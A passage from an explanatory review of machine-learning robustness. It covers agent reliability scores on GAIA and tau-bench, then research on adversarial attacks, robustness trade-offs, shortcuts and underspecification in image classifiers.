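This conclusion depends partly on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.72 for consistency, which left much less room for improvement than its accuracy did. Predictability, which was 0.43 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in their overall reliability. Gemini 3.5 Flash is also about half as far from a perfect reliability score as Claude 3 Haiku.

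The separate scores are more informative. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA includes these results:

| Model | Released | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Faults | Changed environment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
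| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy nearly doubled but outcome consistency hardly changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The researchers switched off random variation in the models' answers where they could, but reasoning models don't offer this option, which may be another cause. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

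Newer models estimated their overall chances of success more accurately, but they were not always better at recognising which tasks they had failed. Given one GAIA task that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved and one that it failed, the chance that it was more confident about the solved one is only 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models broke far fewer rules on tau-bench than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

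### Faults and paraphrases

On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 under faults, and all 15 scored at least 0.91 in changed environments. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical failures well.

The fault test was much milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published procedure, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in about 2 per cent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 calls, it would usually receive no errors. The high scores therefore mostly show that agents can cope with a delay of less than a second. GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 is hard to explain, since so few errors should not reduce its accuracy by more than a third.

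The environment test was also limited. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it left out larger changes that agents encounter in use, such as a reorganised database or a new version of a tool.

Models' scores varied much more under paraphrase, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.86 means its accuracy fell from 76 to about 66 per cent. The three 2026 models in the table did better than the four older ones, so this weakness seems to be shrinking.

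Paraphrasing caused smaller losses on tau-bench, where the best models lost almost nothing. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives a score of 0.87, and its *GPT-5.5* page gives 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent can take only a few kinds of action, so a slight misreading does little harm. On GAIA, the same misreading can start a completely different web search, and later steps build on it.

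Faulty paraphrases may also explain some of the losses on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues removed paraphrases shorter than ten characters but report no check that the others kept their meaning, unlike the careful studies of wording in medical questions. GAIA's marking is strict, so a paraphrase that drops an instruction about the form of the answer could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The environment test supports this suspicion. On GAIA it also altered the questions, for instance by putting them in lower case or adding "please" and "thank you", but accuracy fell only slightly, so an unusual appearance alone doesn't seem to cause the larger losses.

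### Is a separate measure of reliability needed?

Two equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, because one may fail on a known set of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

Under the consistency formula, the minimum outcome consistency is 0.36 for an agent with 80 per cent accuracy, 0.81 at 95 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent. Capability therefore guarantees high consistency only when failures are already rare. Even high accuracy under normal conditions does not guarantee robustness.

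A more serious problem is that an agent can score well by failing consistently. Claude 3 Haiku solved only 12.9 per cent of GAIA tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest of any model. An agent that fails most tasks also has little accuracy to lose, and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives the model a robustness score of 0.98 on tau-bench at 20.5 per cent accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but they say that a weak system can be reliable within its limits, and that developers can more easily correct or work around failures that always occur on the same tasks. They also present their scores as an addition to accuracy. These are good reasons to report the separate scores alongside accuracy, but they don't justify ranking agents by overall reliability. On GAIA, a model with 25.7 per cent accuracy has the same overall reliability,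 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2 per cent accuracy. A simple alternative is the share of tasks that an agent solves in every run, which is similar to the strict score for paraphrased questions.

Consistency is also undesirable for some purposes, such as brainstorming, where a tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight each dimension as appropriate or leave it out.

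They acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover only a narrow part of what agents do, and that they tested only one setup of tools and instructions on each. Tau-bench is also so small that a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. They may also have done fewer runs than the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5 per cent on tau-bench fits 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of 26 tasks, but five complete runs could not produce it. With three runs, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on every task would score 0.33 for outcome consistency by luck alone.

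### Reliability engineering and later models

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. An agent that always fails has a reliability of zero by this definition. Rabanser and colleagues consider the definition unsuitable for agents at present because there is no agreed meaning of failure and no fixed list of the tasks and conditions an agent will meet. They offer their scores as a first step until researchers settle these questions.

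The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) keeps the traditional definition of reliability, but requires developers who claim it to define failure, describe the operating conditions and document their evidence. For an airline's agent, failure could include changing a booking without permission, even if the customer is happy with the new flight. Passing a case to a person counts as a success if the agent recognises that it lacks the information to decide. When the developer changes the model, its instructions or a tool, the affected parts must be retested.

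This approach is better suited to approving a particular agent, while general scores are more useful for comparing models. Pan and colleagues agree that average accuracy doesn't measure reliability. They add recoverability and governability to the original four dimensions, but don't provide new measurements that would show whether later models have improved.

In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a newer set of tests by the data company Toloka, the best model reliably completes 52 per cent of routine business tasks, and half of the models score under a third. Toloka reports that an agent that fails a task usually gives the same wrong answer when it tries again, and that models from rival companies often fail the same task in the same way. If so, running an agent several times and taking the most common answer would help little, and a high consistency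 score would partly reflect repeated mistakes. Toloka concludes that agents misunderstand what a company's rules require. It sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

A new model can also be less reliable than the one it replaces. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study, did worse than its predecessor on the company's workflows. In about two-thirds of the cases that got worse, the agent took an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate support ticket, or entered a wrong value. Toloka could not rule out that OpenAI had changed the service between the tests. The other eleven upgrades that Toloka compared all improved results, so GPT-5.6 looks like an exception. The result also may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which are newer.

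## Whether robustness of one kind brings another

Rabanser and colleagues average several kinds of robustness into one score for each agent, although a model such as Claude 3 Haiku can do well under faults and badly under paraphrase. This average would be more informative if the separate scores were all imperfect measures of the same property. In that case, a method that improves one score should usually improve the others, and different tests should rank models in roughly the same order. Researchers have checked both predictions, mostly on image classifiers.

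### Training against one attack and testing with another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against one kind of small change and attacked them with another. Besides L-infinity, they used L1, a distance that adds up the sizes of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy under attack was:

| Training | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Attacker picks the worse |
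|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Some robustness carries over, but much more in one direction than in the other, and the two attacks rank the specialised networks in opposite orders. Each attack allows some changes that the other does not. Under the L1 limit of about 7.8, an attacker can switch seven values from one end of the brightness scale to the other, which exceeds the L-infinity limit of 4/255 per value. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values in the picture by 4/255 each, for a total of about 48, which exceeds the L1 limit.

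On handwritten digits, training against L-infinity attacks raised accuracy under those attacks from 0 to 91.1 per cent but left accuracy under L1 attacks almost unchanged, at 12.1 per cent compared with 12.4 for the ordinary network. The trained network had learned to ignore brightness values below a threshold. Most pixels in these pictures are black, so an L-infinity attack could not raise them above that threshold, while an L1 attack could raise a few of them well above it.

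An L1 attack that follows the gradient left the network with 66.9 per cent accuracy, because the gradient is zero below the threshold. An attack that doesn't use gradients cut accuracy to 15.0 per cent, so testing with only the first attack would have overstated the network's robustness.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in one artificial task no classifier can do well against both attacks. Suppose each input has one strong clue, +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and 10,000 noisy weak clues that lean towards the label by only 0.02 on average. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 0.04 can reverse the lean of all the weak clues but not the strong clue. An L1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong clue, but doing so uses the whole limit, so the weak clues stay unchanged.

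The classifier typically can't tell a positive input after the L-infinity attack from a negative input after the L1 attack, because in both the strong clue points to "positive" and the weak clues point to "negative". Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so the classifier's average accuracy against the two attacks can't exceed 50 per cent. Real pictures are far more complicated, and the network trained against both attacks did much better than this on CIFAR-10.

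### One method, several shifts

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared four ways to improve robustness: larger models, self-attention (a component that relates distant parts of a picture), more pretraining data, and varied distortions of the training pictures. They tested the methods on several shifts. One test used paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. Another used shop fronts in France, for models trained on shop fronts in North America. A third used pictures of clothing with a changed size, viewpoint or zoom, or with more or less of the garment hidden. Higher scores are better in every column:

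| Method | Renditions | French shop fronts | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 36.1 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 41.3 | not tested | 57.1 |
| Pretraining on ten times the data | 37.2 | not tested | 58.3 |
| AugMix (mixed simple distortions) | 41.1 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made by another network) | 42.2 | 40.9 | 56.3 |

No method helped consistently with every shift. DeepAugment gave the best result on renditions and the worst on French shop fronts. On clothing, every method improved results a little, but by about as much as on the unshifted test.

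The methods that helped with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped with 1,000 real blurry photographs. This seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes poorly predicts robustness to natural ones.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) propose that robustness gains carry over between changes that look alike. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays handled motion blur better, although they had not been trained on motion blur itself.

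To test this more widely, they trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple distortions. They measured the similarity between a distortion and a corruption by comparing how each changed a network's internal description of the pictures. For 12 of 15 corruptions, networks trained on more similar distortions tended to make fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

They then built ten corruptions as unlike those of ImageNet-C as possible, at strengths that an ordinary network found about equally hard:

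| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 42.3% |
| AutoAugment | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7% | 43.4% |
| AugMix | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.0% | 51.7% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training pictures, gained 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new corruptions. It had easily beaten AutoAugment on ImageNet-C but fell behind it on the new corruptions. The combination in the last row kept more than half of its gain, so broad training helps with some unfamiliar corruptions. Five other models that did not rely mainly on distorted training pictures showed no consistent loss, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Rankings can also disagree outside image recognition, as when two measures of robust decisions ranked irrigation plans at Lake Como in nearly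 opposite orders.

### Attacks and backgrounds

Training against attacks can make a model worse at coping with natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested 20 networks trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks of various strengths. These networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on standard pictures, so the researchers compared the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy. The ratio was about the same as for ordinary networks on ImageNet-C but lower on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in people's homes from unusual angles.

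They suspected that the networks trained against attacks relied more on backgrounds. ObjectNet can't show whether this is true, because it also changes the viewpoint and position of the object. A more direct test used images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken either from pictures of the same class or from pictures chosen at random. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy, and one trained against strong L2 attacks lost 18.9 per cent. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks had a larger gap in accuracy between the two kinds of background than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks did.

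A simple linear classifier illustrates why L2 matters more. Suppose the object and the background are equally good clues, and the classifier gives the object a weight of 1 and ignores the background. An L2 attacker with limit ε can then shift the score by ε. If the classifier instead gives each clue a weight of 0.5, the same limit applies to the two changes combined, so the attacker can shift the score by only √(0.5² + 0.5²) × ε, or about 0.71ε. Training against this attacker therefore favours using the background too. An L-infinity attacker can change both clues by the full ε, so dividing the weight doesn't help unless the background clue has a larger scale.

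The harm probably depends on the strength of the attack. Moayeri and colleagues found that the background gaps mostly grew as the limit used in training increased. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports counterexamples to the supposed trade-off at smaller limits.

### Ignoring changes and noticing them

Some robustness demands conflict because a small change to an input can change the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. A network that labels the original correctly and must keep its answer whenever 20 pixels change will wrongly label the new picture a 3.

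Lowering the limit to 19 pixels would prevent this mistake but allow others. Suppose that moving the original 3 sideways by one pixel changes 60 pixel values. The moved digit is still a 3, but it falls outside the limit, so the network may misclassify it. If the limit is 60, the network must classify the moved 3 correctly, but it must also classify the 5 as a 3. No limit works for both pictures, because the 5 is closer to the original than the moved 3 is. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this fault is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure, one could label any picture by copying the label of the nearest example.

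They tested real networks by altering 100 digits automatically and 50 by hand, and asking 40 people to label the results. One network had been proven to give the correct original label to at least 87 per cent of test digits under any alteration within an L-infinity limit of 0.4. On the automatically altered digits within this limit, the network matched the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched people's labels only 63 per cent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when the alteration changes which digit people see, as it did in many of these pictures.

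A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so a developer could avoid many of these errors by choosing a smaller limit. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with limits below 0.1 ignored meaningful changes more often than undefended networks did. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. A similar conflict appeared in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiment with film reviews, where training networks to ignore small changes hardly helped them handle negation.

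### A measure that needs no right answers

Carvalho and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong basis for measuring robustness, because it was designed to measure how well a model does its task. They want a measure that works for shifts of different kinds and sizes, whether they affect few cases or many, and that clearly distinguishes more robust models from less robust ones.

Their proposal, posterior agreement, compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before and after a change. In its simplest form, it multiplies the two probabilities for each answer and adds up the products. Suppose the X-ray program gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on the original scanner and 0.8 on a new one. The agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the second probability were 0.6, the agreement would fall to 0.58, but the program would still answer "pneumonia", so its accuracy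 would stay the same.

Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on models under attack and on models given data from new sources. They report that it distinguished between models better than accuracy did. It also needs no correct labels, so a hospital could use a measure of this kind to check a model on images from a new scanner before doctors have confirmed any diagnoses.

The main weakness of posterior agreement is also that it doesn't use labels. The useless program that labels every patient "healthy" would score 1, the highest possible agreement, if it were completely certain. A hospital mostly wants to know how many diagnoses will be wrong, but posterior agreement can differ sharply between two models that make equally many mistakes. It is a useful addition when labels are missing or when people rely on the probabilities, but these advantages don't make accuracy the wrong basis for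 measuring robustness. In terms of the general definition, Carvalho and colleagues have chosen a different target. A model may also score well on one shift and badly on another, even when the same formula is used for both.

### What different kinds of robustness share

The view that robustness is a single property is partly right, because a generally better model tends to do better under many kinds of change. But standard accuracy may account for much of this. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models in the DeiT3 family lost less accuracy when pictures changed, but they were also more accurate on unchanged pictures. After adjusting for this, the study found a correlation of −0.358 between model size and accuracy on the changed pictures, so larger models tended to do slightly worse than their standard accuracy would predict.

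General ability doesn't protect large pretrained models from attacks. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) tested models that estimate people's ages from photographs, including vision-language models, which process both pictures and text. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the vision-language models were unusually robust to common corruptions. Yet attacks reliably succeeded against every model with changes of less than one brightness step out of 255. Robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks were both higher on CelebA than on other collections, so they rose together to some extent. However, the models may have seen the same celebrities in training, which could explain the higher scores without any general robustness.

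Robustness to attacks guarantees some robustness to noise. If no change within a certain L2 distance alters a model's answer, random noise of that size can't alter it either. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that increasing this distance provably makes a model more robust to random noise. Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits that a model can be robust to noise and still be vulnerable to attacks.

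A guarantee for one set of changes also covers any set inside it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a guarantee within an L2 distance of 1.74 covers every L-infinity change of up to 8/255, because changing all 3,072 values by that much gives an L2 distance of just under 1.74. Conversely, a guarantee for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to about 0.03, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single value.

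## Why robustness is hard to achieve

No model can meet some demands for robustness, however well its developers train it. Hornischer proved this for demands that combine four principles, each of which looks reasonable:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, the model shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all.
- If there are inputs on which the model doesn't show a trustworthy behaviour, then on at least one input it robustly doesn't show it. For example, a program that reads handwritten digits should have no trouble withholding the label "2" from a completely black picture.
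- If a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the property of not being easily tricked into it. A model has this property on an input if it either shows the behaviour there or robustly doesn't.

Together, these principles imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no boundary. If the program assigns the label "2" to one of the pictures close to a given picture, it must assign that label to all of them.

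### Proof of the simple case

The simplest version needs only the second principle and two assumptions. One is that "robustly" means no change smaller than a fixed size ε alters the answer. The other is that any realistic image can change gradually into any other while remaining realistic at every stage.

A program that is robust on every realistic image must give all of them the same label. If it labeled one picture "2" and another "7", the path between them could be divided into steps smaller than ε. A step that small can't change a robust program's label, so each picture along the path would have the same label as the one before it. The last picture would then be labeled "2", which contradicts its label of "7".

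The proof is sound, so any objection must be to its assumptions. Hornischer claims only that the assumption of a connected path has some intuitive plausibility. The full theorem doesn't need that assumption, but with a fixed ε the result is harmless if the classes are far enough apart. If every picture of a cat is more than ε away from every picture of a dog, with no realistic pictures in between, a program can give each group its own answer.

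The demand also covers every input, so the theorem allows a program to be robust on 99.9 per cent of pictures and fail only on the few near a boundary. The theorem therefore explains why perfect robustness is the wrong goal for many tasks, but not why the best CIFAR-10 classifier gets only about 75 per cent of pictures right under attack.

Hornischer's non-uniform and probabilistic definitions both avoid the problem. The non-uniform definition requires only a tiny margin for a picture near the boundary between "2" and "7", so the steps along the path shrink as they approach the boundary and never cross it. This gives up the third principle, because the pictures on which the program can be tricked lie exactly on the boundary. A boundary has no width, so none of these pictures is surrounded by others on which the program can also be tricked. In practice, a margin smaller than a computer's rounding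 error is useless, and setting a minimum margin brings back the original problem.

The probabilistic definition, which allows some nearby inputs to change the answer, also avoids the theorem only by dropping the third principle. It doesn't fully satisfy the first either, because a program could count as robustly answering "2" around a picture that it labels "7". Its practical drawback is greater, because an attacker will look for exactly the exceptions that the definition allows.

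A developer can also let the program abstain near the boundary, as randomised smoothing does. If the band where it abstains is wider than ε, no change of size ε or less can turn the answer from "2" to "7", although it can still make the program abstain.

### The cost in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which high accuracy rules out robustness. The task resembles Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, but it involves only one kind of attack, and robustness conflicts with standard accuracy.

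Each case has one strong clue, which is always 1 or −1 and is right 95 per cent of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each an independent random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single weak clue is barely better than a guess, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change every clue by 0.06 can make the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class, while hardly affecting the strong clue.

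A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy makes at most 10 errors in 1,000 cases. The strong clue is wrong in 50 of those cases, and the classifier gets at least 40 of the 50 right, so when the clues conflict it follows the weak ones at least 80 per cent of the time. The attacker then reverses the weak clues in every case. In 950 cases, the strong clue is now right and the weak clues are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the original conflicts, so it still follows the weak clues at least 80 per cent of the time and gets at most 190 right. In the other 50, all the clues now point the wrong way. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 per cent.

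In general, if the strong clue is right with probability *p* and the classifier's standard error is δ,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × *p* / (1 − *p*)

A classifier with 96 per cent standard accuracy can get at most 76 per cent under the attack. A classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95 per cent with or without the attack. More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

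The theorem is about one artificial task, and the dispute is over whether real images resemble it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that they don't. They measured the L-infinity distance between the closest two training images with different labels, leaving aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures:

| Images | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
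|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Yang and colleagues proved that if different classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate under every change up to *r*. On CIFAR-10, an attacked picture is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

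The proof is correct, but the measurements only weakly support that conclusion. Two pictures are at least 0.212 apart in L-infinity if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, which is true of almost any two photographs. A sample from Tsipras's artificial task would pass the same test, even though the trade-off is unavoidable in that task. With 10,000 weak clues, any two cases almost certainly differ by more than 4 on at least one clue, while the attacker can change each clue by only 0.06. Applying the nearest-class rule also requires knowing every possible picture of each class, not just those in the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the available images.

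Their training experiments are better evidence. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to a method that penalises changes in the output when a picture changes slightly. On pictures of house numbers, standard accuracy rose from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and accuracy under attack from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Since both improved, at least part of the usual trade-off between the two comes from how people train these networks.

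Robust classifiers are still usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 184 robust classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with the usual L-infinity limit, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point. These measurements cover existing methods, and nobody has proved that robustness on real images requires such a loss.

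### The cost in data

A network trained against attacks usually copes well with attacks on its own training pictures, but on CIFAR-10 one such network was about 50 percentage points less accurate under attack on test pictures than on training pictures. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the training set may be too small, and they prove that this can happen even in a very simple task.

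Suppose each case has 10,000 features. Each feature averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with bell-curve noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights. It multiplies each feature of a new case by the matching feature of the example and adds the products. For a case of the same class, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its sign is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

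An attacker who can change every feature by 0.25 can lower this total by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise in the single example gives a typical weight a size of about 4 instead of 1, so the attack lowers the total by about 10,200, which is usually enough to reverse the answer or bring it close to a coin toss. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, and the attack then lowers the total by only about 5,400. This leaves the classifier right under attack more than 99 per cent of the time.

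Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra examples to achieve robustness in this task. When the noise level makes one example just enough for good standard accuracy, the number needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√*d*, apart from a logarithmic factor, where *d* is the number of features.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. In a second task, every feature is exactly 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra data. Pixels in pictures of handwritten digits are mostly close to black or white, which may explain why researchers made progress on digits much sooner than on CIFAR-10. Later gains from training on hundreds of millions of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures also fit the theory, but they don't establish that lack of data is the main obstacle.

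### The cost in model size

A model's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is small, a small change to the input can't alter the output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with *p* parameters that closely fits *n* examples with *d* input values each has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

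√(*nd*/*p*)

Plain fitting takes about *n* parameters. For pictures of handwritten digits, with *d* = 784, a model of that size would have a constant of at least about 28. Reducing it to 1 would take 784 times as many parameters. The law rests on three assumptions:

- The correct answers contain some random noise, and the model fits the training examples more closely than this noise would allow if it had learned only the true pattern.
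- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Bell-curve data in many dimensions have this property.

The proof depends mainly on the third assumption. A nearly constant function is unlikely to match random answers. If its Lipschitz constant is *L*, the chance that it matches all *n* of them is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*². Solving for *L* gives the law, which is that *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

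Several later results have tested these assumptions. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) obtained the same rate under weaker conditions, such as when examples depend on one another. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the third assumption, but according to Peter the resulting bound lacks the factor *d*. Without that factor, the law no longer implies that smooth fitting takes far more parameters than plain fitting, so that conclusion depends on the assumption about the data.

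Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. The law gives only the minimum size a robust model needs, and doesn't guarantee that a model of that size will be robust. Peter cites a proof that one simple type of network remains non-robust at any size.

Bubeck and Sellke used the law to guess that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks that had been trained for robustness on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion. They rightly call this discussion "highly speculative", because the guess depends on the effective dimension of the images, which is the number of ways in which the images really vary. They put it at about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, but also mention an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, a dimension of 40 would imply only 0.56 billion parameters, which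 networks of the time already had. They give a reason why the true figure could be higher, but the guess can't show that existing models are too small.

### Shortcuts

Training reduces a model's errors on the training data, regardless of which clues the model uses. A shortcut is a clue that works on the training data but has no reliable connection to the task. Hornischer describes a model that recognises cows by the grass around them, and Freiesleben and Grote mention a pneumonia detector that relied on hooks at the edges of X-rays.

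Suppose half of a program's training X-rays come from a hospital where 90 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 10 per cent do. If each hospital prints its own mark on its X-rays, a program can reach 90 per cent accuracy by using the mark and ignoring the lungs. The test X-rays come from the same two hospitals, so the test won't reveal the problem. At a third hospital with an unfamiliar mark, the program might do no better than guessing.

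DeGrave and colleagues found a very similar problem in programs that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected patients had often come from different sources, and the programs relied partly on signs of the source, such as text markers. They did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts of this kind are a common cause of failure in many areas of machine learning.

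The examples are well documented, but how many failures come from shortcuts is a matter of judgement. Whether a clue is a shortcut depends on where people will use the program. On a farm, grass is good evidence of a cow, and ignoring it would make the program somewhat less accurate. Developers can remove a shortcut they know about, for example by cropping out the marks, but the program may then rely on another one that nobody has noticed.

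### Predictive features that people can't see

The weak clues in Tsipras's task indicate the class even in new cases, so they are not shortcuts in this sense, but they are easy to reverse. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real pictures contain such clues. They altered each training picture very slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set seemed full of wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered test pictures far better than chance. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the new class.

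This would explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both may have learned the same patterns. It would also explain why training against attacks reduces standard accuracy, because such training stops a network from using clues that are useful but fragile. The experiment establishes that such clues exist, but not that every adversarial example depends on them. Some may result from flaws in a particular network.

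If these clues were the only important difference between people and networks, a network trained to ignore them should classify pictures much as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. One might answer "lion" and the other "race car". The researchers then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers.

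Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be one half by design, because when two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person. The results for 17 other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, are more informative. They matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while people matched one another 81.3 per cent of the time. The pictures were unusually hard, but robustness to small changes clearly doesn't make a network rely on the same features as people.

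### Equal scores, different models

Underspecification means that the training data and the test score don't determine which of many possible models a developer gets. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal test scores can behave differently in use, even when their training differed only in the random numbers used to start it.

In the example of the two hospitals, one program might score 90 per cent on the test by detecting the mark and another by examining the lungs. A developer who chooses by test score would have no reason to prefer the better one. Underspecification is therefore a limitation of the test, which cannot distinguish a model with a fault, such as a shortcut, from a sound one.

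Miller and colleagues found that tumour detectors with equal test scores performed very differently at a new hospital, but standard accuracy was a good guide on many of the other tasks they studied. Underspecification is a measured problem in some applications, but it isn't universal. A fairly direct remedy is to test candidate models under the conditions in which people will use them.

### Will larger models solve the problem?

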